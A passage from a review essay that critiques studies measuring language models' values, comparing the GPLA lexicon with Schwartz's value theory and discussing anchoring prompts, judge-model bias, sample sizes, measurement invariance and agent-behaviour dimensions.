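as small as possible. Suppose the preferred answer scores .6 on a value and the rejected one .2. The expression is then −.4 for any target of .6 or more, and +.4 for any target of .2 or less. Each such pair pulls the target up, so if people usually prefer the higher-scoring answer, the target can reach the maximum of 1. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to bring the model's scores closer to the targets.

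The trained model scored −1.26 for harmlessness and 2.16 for helpfulness with GPLA's dimensions, and −1.40 and 2.13 with Schwartz's ten values (higher is better on both). These differences are small, and Ye and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary when the training is repeated. An earlier version of the method, which used Schwartz's values and a judge built for them, scored −1.52 and 2.15. So changing the judge and other details while keeping Schwartz's values improved harmlessness by .12, nearly as much as the .14 gained by changing the value system.

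The targets may also have mattered. The original researchers set Schwartz's targets by hand, with 1 for achievement and 0 for hedonism. The new procedure gave achievement 0 and hedonism 1, although Ye and colleagues describe the two sets of targets as closely matching. A model rewarded for endorsing pleasure as strongly as benevolence could well become a little less harmless. In that case, part of GPLA's advantage comes from an odd target for Schwartz's values.

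GPLA's own targets were 1 for every dimension except risk-taking, which had −1. Self-competence, which covers confidence, recognition and achievement, was therefore a goal of training. In the safety test, however, it counted against a model, and its weight (−.89) was the largest in magnitude of any dimension.

The two results are compatible, because people may prefer confident, proactive answers even if the models that give them are less safe. Each weight in the classifier also depends on the other four dimensions. Self-competence has only six words, and the two results may depend on different ones. But a developer who wants a safe model can't tell from these results whether to raise or lower self-competence.

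### Coverage

Ye and colleagues also argue that their lexicon covers more of what happens in conversations. They examined 512 real conversations and found that at least six of the lexicon's 123 words were relevant to each one, while Schwartz's ten values were relevant to 93% of them.

A list of 123 words has over twelve times as many chances to match as a list of ten. Schwartz's values are broad categories, comparable to GPLA's five dimensions, and his equivalent of the 123 words would be the 57 items in his questionnaire. The researchers also selected four kinds of conversation that were likely to involve values, such as describing characters and improving business strategies. Ten categories devised for people covered nearly all of these conversations, which is impressive if the judge's generous standard of relevance can be trusted.

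Even a fair test of coverage would compare only word lists. GPLA's five dimensions could be a poor summary of its lexicon even if the lexicon were excellent.

### Schwartz's values applied to models

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) found that how well Schwartz's values fit language models depends on the prompt. We would expect a poor fit if models needed a value system of their own. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, Schwartz's 57-statement questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. They mapped the correlations between the 19 values and compared the map with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

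With only the questionnaire's instructions, the models' answers barely varied and the maps looked little like the human one. The sum of squared differences ranged from .42 to .92, where 0 would be a perfect match. People rank caring for those close to them first and obeying rules 16th, but GPT-4 ranked them 18th and first. Giving the models a name, a demographic profile or an invented character usually helped, though unevenly. The best results came from anchoring prompts such as "Answer as a person that is protecting the natural environment". With these, the sum fell to between .10 and .23, and the models' value structures correlated with the human one at .87 to .95.

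Rozen and colleagues also explained why anchoring works. The anchored value gets the highest score, and the other values score lower the further they are from it on Schwartz's circle, roughly following a cosine curve. This pattern is enough to produce the circle mathematically. Suppose value *i* is at angle *θᵢ* and a prompt anchored at angle *α* gives it a score of cos(*θᵢ* − *α*). If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between any two values across the prompts is the cosine of the angle between them, as in the idealised version of Schwartz's circle. The models' achievement was to infer from one value how a person who holds it would rate the other 18. This takes good knowledge of human values, but someone acting a part can have that knowledge too. GPLA borrowed these prompts, replacing the person with an AI assistant.

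The benchmark *Value Portrait* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that questionnaire statements are unlike anything people ask a chatbot. Its 284 items pair real user queries with model responses. People first rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts, and the researchers checked which ratings correlated with those people's scores on Schwartz's values. The researchers then had 44 models rate the items. The models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. However, an item that indicates benevolence in people may not indicate it in a model. Checking this would require comparing models' ratings with their behaviour.

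Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, come closer to such a check. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 and other models responding to thousands of real user queries. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they subtracted the average activity in responses that did not express the value from the average in responses that did. They did this with and without a prompt telling the model to hold the value, then extracted the direction common to the two results. Two components from a PCA of the ten common directions explained 72.5% of the variance. The four higher-order groups appeared roughly where Schwartz's theory puts them, with an *R*² of .6 to .7.

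Because these directions come from a model's activity, researchers can also test whether they affect its output. When Han and colleagues added the vector for a value to Qwen's activity, the model's questionnaire scores for that value rose by about two points on a six-point scale. On a separate benchmark, vectors for power increased power-seeking and those for benevolence reduced it. So Schwartz's categories correspond to something in the model that can change its behaviour. But Han and colleagues looked only for his ten values, and might have had the same success with rationality or risk-taking. Their result therefore supports using Schwartz's values but doesn't show that they are the best choice.

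*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with people so far, covering 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Each model answered 242 survey questions in 625 invented situations. Zhang and colleagues converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and measured how far the models' scores were from people's.

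The models were mostly outside the human range. On average, people were .53 from the human mean, while models the researchers classed as closed-source were .98 from it and those classed as open-source were .75 from it. Individual models ranged from .41 for a small Hunyuan model to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

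Neither an unusual position nor a low score for hedonism means that the system is wrong. The more serious problem is how Zhang and colleagues obtained the scores. The survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, so five language models voted on which values each question measured. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, so a model that calls friends very important gets a higher score for seeking excitement. Benevolence, which Schwartz defines as the welfare of people one is close to, fits the question much better.

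This may help explain why the results disagree with *Value Portrait*. In Zhang and colleagues' main table, stimulation is the top value for nine of the 12 closed-source models, and benevolence is among the top three for only one. In *Value Portrait*, benevolence was among the values that models favoured most. The two studies used different models, but such a large disagreement suggests that the scores depend heavily on the questions. An established value system doesn't guarantee a sound measurement. Zhang and colleagues recommend developing "LLM-native" methods, because questionnaires designed for humans may miss values that models have and people don't.

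### The values assistants express most often

Anthropic has data on the values its Claude models express in practice. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to do more than report facts. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that appeared to influence a response, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values in each conversation. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

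This produced 3,307 different values, which the researchers grouped as practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective or personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all occurrences. The table shows where the ten most common values belong in each system. The GPLA column uses the published loadings and gives the closest listed word where a value is missing. The last column is a judgement based on Schwartz's definitions.

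| Value | Share of conversations | GPLA | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Missing; "support" is in social responsibility | Benevolence |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | Social responsibility | Achievement |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Social responsibility | Benevolence, if it means honesty |
| Clarity | 16.6% | Missing; "comprehension" is in social responsibility | None |
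| Thoroughness | 14.3% | Missing; "diligence" is in rule-following | None |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | Rule-following | Achievement |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | Missing; "excellence" is in self-competence | Achievement |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | Missing; "honesty" is in social responsibility | Self-direction |
| Analytical rigour | 5.5% | Missing; "logic" is in rationality | None |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | Social responsibility | None |

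Neither system does much to distinguish assistants on these values. Suppose one model is accurate but secretive about its reasoning, and another explains itself openly but makes mistakes. GPLA puts both accuracy and transparency in social responsibility, so the two models could get the same score. Schwartz's system has no obvious place for accuracy. The older ValueLex system would do better, since it puts accuracy in competence and explainability in integrity.

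GPLA's rationality dimension does give it an advantage over Schwartz's values. Huang and colleagues report that all of Schwartz's values have an equivalent among the values they found in models' responses, but that few human frameworks include epistemic values such as logical coherence. Schwartz's values therefore leave out much of what an assistant's work involves.

This may reflect the tasks people bring to Claude rather than a difference between models and people. Huang and colleagues also recorded the values that users stated. Six of the users' ten most common values were the same as Claude's: authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, thoroughness and accuracy. People who want help with a report care about clarity and accuracy too, at least while they are writing it. Schwartz's questionnaire measures what matters to people in life as a whole, where such values are less prominent.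 A value system for people at work might therefore suit an assistant better than either of the systems compared here.

A lexical study also needs variation, which frequency does not measure. If every model values helpfulness to the same degree, helpfulness can't form a dimension, however often it appears. Huang and colleagues did not derive dimensions from correlations, and most of their data came from a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their list can be used to find gaps in a value system, but the ten most frequent values might be different for another company's assistant.

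### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of structure would use the same words for both systems, including words that suit neither. People who know Schwartz's theory would assign the words to his values, and the analysis would allow for overlap between neighbouring values. The researchers would test both systems on models not used to derive either. All 33 of GPLA's models date from 2024 or earlier, so many newer ones are available.

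For the ratings, the researchers could borrow the method used in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 35 people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority, with room for only eight statements in the top column and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and Zheng, Ren and colleagues divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes. No person or model could rate every statement highly, so a general tendency to endorse values couldn't affect the results.

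Zheng and colleagues found that how closely the models resembled people varied considerably between model families and depended on the wording of the prompt. Two Qwen models gave nearly the same ranking every time, leaving little variation from which to derive a structure. The study can't show whether GPLA or Schwartz's system is better, because its statements were organised around Schwartz's 19 values and it used similarity to people as its standard. But researchers could use the same procedure with statements drawn equally from both systems.

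To compare how well the two systems predict behavior, researchers would need outcomes that don't come from the text in which they measured the values. They could measure values in a model's ordinary advice and then record what the model does when two goals conflict, for instance when it can finish a task only by breaking a rule. They could then use Hanel and colleagues' method to test whether adding GPLA's dimensions to Schwartz's values improves the prediction.

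Such a comparison should also include people. Ye and colleagues could apply their whole procedure to advice written by humans, using the same questions and the same judge. If the five dimensions described human advice just as well, they would be a value system for giving advice rather than one for language models.

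## Do the dimensions belong to the models or to the method?

Two studies disagree about how models' values are related. Using ValueLex, Biedma and colleagues found three dimensions (competence, character and integrity) that they say do not inherently conflict. Using GPLA, Ye and colleagues found five, and risk-taking correlates negatively with three of the other four. Both teams studied chatbots from the same few years, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral, Tulu and Baichuan. Their methods differ much more than their models do, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

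| | ValueLex | GPLA |
|---|---|---|
| Value words | Words that models list as their own values | Mostly words that Kaleido assigns to models' text |
| Respondents | 525, from 32 models under various sampling settings | 693, from 33 models under 21 prompts |
| What links two words | Appearing in the same answers, then similar meaning | Scores that rise and fall together across respondents |
| Scale | Listed or not listed | Support minus opposition, from −1 to 1 |

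A chatbot asked for its values has little reason to list "adventure" or "thrill-seeking", so ValueLex could hardly have found a risk-taking dimension. The two studies' findings about conflict differ mostly because GPLA has this dimension. The six correlations among GPLA's other four dimensions are all positive, from .02 to .40.

Whether models' values appear to conflict also depends on scaling. Neither paper reports centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average score from their individual scores. As a rough check on GPLA, if its five dimension scores have equal variances, centring changes the correlation between self-competence and social responsibility from .16 to about −.41, and between self-competence and rationality from .02 to about −.54. Part of this drop comes from centring itself, which makes even five unrelated scores correlate at −.25. Still, a respondent can support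 two values more than other respondents do while giving one much higher priority than the other, so the claim that models' values do not conflict could be true of absolute support but false of priorities.

### Anchoring prompts as a source of structure

Ye and colleagues wanted an alternative to Schwartz's theory, but 19 of their 21 prompts each state one of his 19 refined values. The other two are the default instruction to be a helpful assistant and a prompt about animal welfare. Five of the prompts tell a model to value security, tradition or conformity, which are at one end of the risk-taking dimension, and four tell it to value independence, excitement or pleasure, which are at the other end.

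An invented example shows how such prompts can create a dimension. Four models write about adventure and stability under three prompts. Each cell gives the adventure score, then the stability score.

| Model | Default prompt | Told to want excitement | Told to want safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .4, .4 | .7, .1 | .1, .7 |
| B | .4, .6 | .7, .3 | .1, .9 |
| C | .6, .4 | .9, .1 | .3, .7 |
| D | .6, .6 | .9, .3 | .3, .9 |

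Under the default prompt, a model that scores higher than the others on adventure is no more or less likely to score high on stability. The excitement prompt raises every model's adventure score by .3 and lowers its stability score by .3, and the safety prompt does the reverse. Across all 12 respondents, the correlation between the two scores is −.86, and a PCA gives one dimension that accounts for 93% of the variance, with loadings of .96 for adventure and −.96 for stability. Both results come entirely from the prompts, since the correlation returns to 0 if we subtract each prompt's average from the scores under that prompt.

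Ye and colleagues could run the same check on their data, or see whether risk-taking still appears without the nine prompts about security, tradition, conformity, independence, excitement and pleasure, but they report neither test.

The dimension would still be meaningful even if it disappeared. In the example, the excitement prompt doesn't mention stability, so the models have to infer that an assistant who wants excitement would care less about stability. As in Rozen and colleagues' study, this inference requires knowledge of how human values relate to each other. It doesn't show what the models favour when nobody has assigned them a value.

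The prompts cover some of the five dimensions more than others. Five prompts are about caring, justice, tolerance, nature or animals, which belong with social responsibility. One is about obedience to "all rules and laws", and another is about ambition and success, which is close to self-competence. None is about objectivity, evidence or logic. The prompts therefore explain rationality least, which makes it the dimension most likely to reflect a difference between the models themselves. It is also the smallest dimension, with four words, and prompts about evidence and logic might have made it larger.

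Ye and colleagues defend anchoring on the grounds that it covers more of the range of possible values than changing the sampling settings does, and that companies commonly assign roles to their chatbots anyway. Researchers can't derive dimensions from respondents who all answer alike, but anchoring widens the range only in the directions the prompts name, and here Schwartz's theory supplied nearly all the names. Writing one prompt for each of GPLA's 123 words would widen the range without favouring his theory. To study the roles companies assign, researchers could sample the instructions companies actually use.

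#### How many respondents are there?

The sample size of 693 also makes the correlations look more precise than they are. With 693 independent respondents, two unrelated values would correlate between about −.07 and .07 in 95% of samples. If the differences come mainly from the prompts, the effective sample size is closer to 21, and the range is −.43 to .43. If they come mainly from the models, it is at most 33, and the range is −.34 to .34.

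The 33 models are not independent either. Seven are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Another seven are Llama 2 or models that other developers trained from it (four versions of Tulu 2 and two of Vicuna). Related models probably share many tendencies, and the analysis counts each shared tendency several times.

Before deriving the dimensions, Ye and colleagues set aside half of the data and bootstrapped the rest to get at least five data points for each variable. Bootstrapping means drawing respondents at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed. It is a standard way to estimate uncertainty, but it can't make up for a small sample, because drawing the same respondent twice adds a row to the data without adding information.

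### The judge model's associations

The judge model's scores for 17 models in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* roughly followed Schwartz's circle even without anchoring prompts, so such prompts can't fully explain that pattern. The paper itself suggests that what the judge had learned about values contributed to it.

If the judge's score for one value affects its score for another with a related meaning, similarity of meaning may look like shared priorities. Suppose models' support for safety and their support for tradition are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, but the judge adds half of each to its score for the other. The variance of each score is then 1 + .25 = 1.25, and their covariance is .5 + .5 = 1, so they correlate at .80. If the judge subtracts half instead, as it might with adventure and stability, the scores correlate at −.80. Adding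 or subtracting only a quarter still produces correlations of .47 and −.47.

People's ratings have a similar problem, since respondents may rate two words alike because the words have similar meanings. But each person rates their own values and understands the words in their own way, so some of the odd associations cancel out. In GPLA, one judge scores all 693 respondents, so any odd association it makes affects all of them. The word list still contains pairs of similar words that the judge could score alike: equity and equality, timeliness and punctuality, and legality and law-abiding behaviour. Both words of each pair are in the same dimension.

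Ye, Xie and colleagues offer evidence that the scores are valid. They took four pairs of values from different theories, such as "uncertainty avoidance" and "discomfort with ambiguity", whose scores should correlate if they are valid. The judge's scores for these pairs correlated at .57 on average, against .21 for questionnaires that the models filled in themselves. However, the same judge produced both scores in each pair, and the two names often mean nearly the same thing, so a judge that relied on the names would also produce correlated scores.

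*Value Portrait* makes a related objection, that methods for scoring values in text identify the values a reader perceives without consulting anyone who holds them. The study therefore had people rate how well each response matched their own thoughts.

Researchers could easily test how much the judge contributes by shuffling all the statements from the models' answers and assigning them at random to 693 invented respondents. These respondents have no values, so any correlations beyond chance must come from how the judge scores individual statements. If a PCA of the shuffled data gave the same five dimensions, they would describe the judge's understanding of the words, or how values combine within single statements. A second judge with different training would also help, though it may have learned many of the same associations from human writing.

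The main reply is that free text avoids the biases of questionnaires, and good evidence supports part of this. The correlations in the models' questionnaire answers were almost all positive, apparently because some models agree with almost any item, and centring the answers didn't bring them into line with Schwartz's theory. Scoring free text avoids this bias, but the results then depend on how the judge tends to score.

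### English words and developers' principles

GPLA's lexicon is supposed to come from the models, but the researchers' method of removing overlapping words strongly favoured Kaleido's vocabulary, because they kept whichever word was more frequent. In the three collections that Kaleido labelled, each distinct value occurred between 56 and 174 times on average, compared with seven times in the ValueLex collection, where the models had supplied the words themselves. So when a model's own word overlapped with one of Kaleido's, the researchers usually kept Kaleido's. Kaleido learned its words from GPT-4's lists of what people might consider in everyday human situations, and those lists are unlikely to include values peculiar to machines.

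The lexicon is also entirely English, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Twelve of the 33 models come from Chinese developers, and a model's values may appear different in another language. The connotations of English words matter too. When ValueLlama scored 791 human blogs, both men and women averaged about −.4 for conformity, while their averages for Schwartz's other nine values were all positive. Schwartz defines conformity as restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms, which few people would reject so firmly, but in everyday English the word suggests following the crowd. GPLA likewise puts "conformity" at the negative end of risk-taking but "law-abiding behaviour" in rule-following. The two might belong to the same dimension in a language whose word for conformity has more positive connotations.

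The dimensions may also come from developers' principles. Companies train chatbots to be unbiased, accessible and professional, and all three words appear in GPLA's social responsibility dimension. A model that repeats its developer's principles may still hold them, much as people hold values they learned from their parents. The results are misleading only if the principles affect what the model writes about values but little else it does.

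This problem is more serious for ValueLex. A company's published principles are a list of good qualities with no obvious conflicts among them, and so are the answers that Biedma and colleagues collected. In GPLA, a principle that every developer teaches equally well raises all the scores, so it creates no dimension. It can contribute to a dimension only if some models learn it better than others or depart from it more readily when a prompt gives them a different goal. Ye and colleagues included only instruction-tuned models because those are what the public uses. Adding the pretrained versions would help show which correlations come from later training.

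### What a correlation over five scores proves

Ye and colleagues' best evidence that their results do not depend on the questions is that each model's five scores from ordinary prompts correlated with its five scores from harmful ones, at .87 on average. For nine of the 17 models, the correlation was .945 or higher.

Five pairs of numbers are very few. With so few, a correlation has to reach about .88 before researchers would conventionally call it significant. Fourteen of the 17 models did, so the agreement is not just luck. But a high correlation may reflect a profile that all chatbots share. Here are two invented models, each with scores from a different set of prompts:

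| | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ordinary prompts | .8 | .1 | .6 | .6 | .7 |
| Model B, harmful prompts | .7 | .0 | .7 | .5 | .6 |

These scores come from two different models but correlate at .95, mostly because both models score low on risk-taking. Without that score, the correlation falls to .45. Ye and colleagues' figure of .87 would mean more if they had also reported how highly the scores of different models correlate.

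Even then, it would concern the models' profiles and not the structure. To use risk-taking as a dimension, researchers need to know whether models that score higher than others on ordinary prompts also score higher on harmful ones. They can check by correlating the 17 models' scores on the two sets of prompts, separately for each dimension.

This result is also in some tension with the earlier paper on the scoring method, which has several of the same authors. In that paper, Ye, Xie and colleagues suggested that models, unlike people, may not have one stable set of values, and they presented being able to measure values in a specific context as an advantage.

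### Do human tests measure the same thing in models?

Psychologists ask a similar question when they give one questionnaire to two groups of people. A test has measurement invariance if its items are related to the underlying quality in the same way in both groups. For one item, the usual model is

$$\text{answer}=\tau+\lambda\times\text{underlying value}+\text{error}$$

The loading *λ* describes how strongly the answer depends on the value, and the intercept *τ* is the answer expected from someone who scores zero on that value. If only the loadings are equal in the two groups, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things. To compare the groups' averages, they also need equal intercepts. Otherwise, one group may score higher just because it agrees with more statements.

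Language models seem to fail this test. Biedma and colleagues cite work by Dorner and others, who found that models' tendency to agree makes their personality scores hard to compare with people's. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a later paper from the same group, which found that models' answers to personality questionnaires do not reproduce the human factor structure. Loadings cannot be equal if the items do not form the same factors.

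These findings support the decision by Biedma and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues to look for new dimensions. But a new value system needs invariance too, which for GPLA means that the loadings stay the same across prompts. "Safety" may mean protecting the user in a default model's advice, but avoiding any change in the advice of a model told to value tradition. If so, the word's loading will differ between the two sets of advice, and pooling them will give a dimension that describes neither. Ye and colleagues could compare loadings across groups of prompts, as lexical researchers do across countries.

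Writing new questionnaire items for models isn't enough either. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Juan Manuel Contreras in which 25 models answered a questionnaire made specifically for language models, and their answers still differed from their behaviour.

### Starting from actions

Zhao and colleagues' own study, from September 2026, looks for dimensions in what AI agents do and uses no value words. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in a series of steps, such as running commands or searching the web. The researchers collected 345,667 records of complete runs that other teams had published and analysed a sample of 27,803. The sample covers 80 models, including many from 2026, and 12 kinds of task, such as software engineering, research and customer dialogue.

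The researchers described each run with 318 features. For 211 of these, a language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. They then calculated how often each activity occurred, when it occurred and what followed it. The other 107 came from a standard program that counts kinds of words, such as pronouns or expressions of certainty. They then adjusted every feature for the task and for the software that connected the model to its tools.

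A feature had to pass three tests before they used it:

| Test | Features left |
|---|---|
| A model's average on a task is much the same in two random halves of its runs | 179 |
| Differences between models on one task tend to recur on others | 118 |
| At least 10% of the variance lies between models | 79 |

These tests deal with several of the problems in the value studies. They remove features that reflect only the task. The factor analysis uses one average per model, so repeated runs do not count as extra respondents. Nobody told the models to hold particular values for the study.

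The analysis gave six dimensions. Two concern actions. Planful models keep stating what they will do next, and deliberate models analyse what they have just seen before acting. The other four concern wording, and the researchers called them talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. "Responsible" describes models that use words such as "we", "you" and "please", so it has little in common with GPLA's social responsibility.

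Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time. The two action dimensions had congruences of at least .97 with the originals every time. The wording dimensions were less stable. Their number ranged from three to six, and the absolutist dimension had a congruence of only .61 when the researchers left out software engineering. Their table of scores also seems to list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries are more than three standard deviations apart on the absolutist dimension, so that dimension probably depends on something besides the model. Ye and colleagues could test GPLA similarly by leaving out one group of prompts at a time.

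Starting from actions still requires a model to judge what each step contains. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's labels with a person's on 56 steps. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was .30 overall, .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person found it in 11. Planning and reasoning define the two action dimensions. Many of the features also count the same labels in different ways, such as the share of planning early, midway and late in a run. These features would correlate even if the labels were wrong, much as near-synonyms do in a value lexicon. High congruence shows that the procedure gives the same result repeatedly, but this could happen even if the labeller were consistently mistaken.

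#### Links with conduct

On the action dimensions, more planful models completed more tasks (a correlation of .38), while those with more "responsible" wording completed fewer (−.31). Both dimensions also correlate with release date (.42 and −.68). Newer models are presumably more capable for many reasons, so planning may not be why they succeed.

The models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to how they acted. Zhao and colleagues compared the six dimensions with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They expected planful models to describe themselves as conscientious, for instance, but the correlation was .12, and none of the expected correlations was significant. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about .30. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison included only about 65 models, so the true correlation could still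 be .30 for some pairs. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shen and others that found a similar gap between the values models state and the choices they make.

This is a concern for ValueLex, which relies on what models say about themselves. The implications for GPLA, which scores advice, are less clear. Giving advice is closer to a chatbot's usual work, but recommending caution to a user is different from being cautious with the user's files. Researchers would need data on both behaviors from the same models to test whether they are correlated. Only GPT-4o appears in both Ye and colleagues' and Zhao and colleagues' lists, so researchers would first have to score the advice of newer models.
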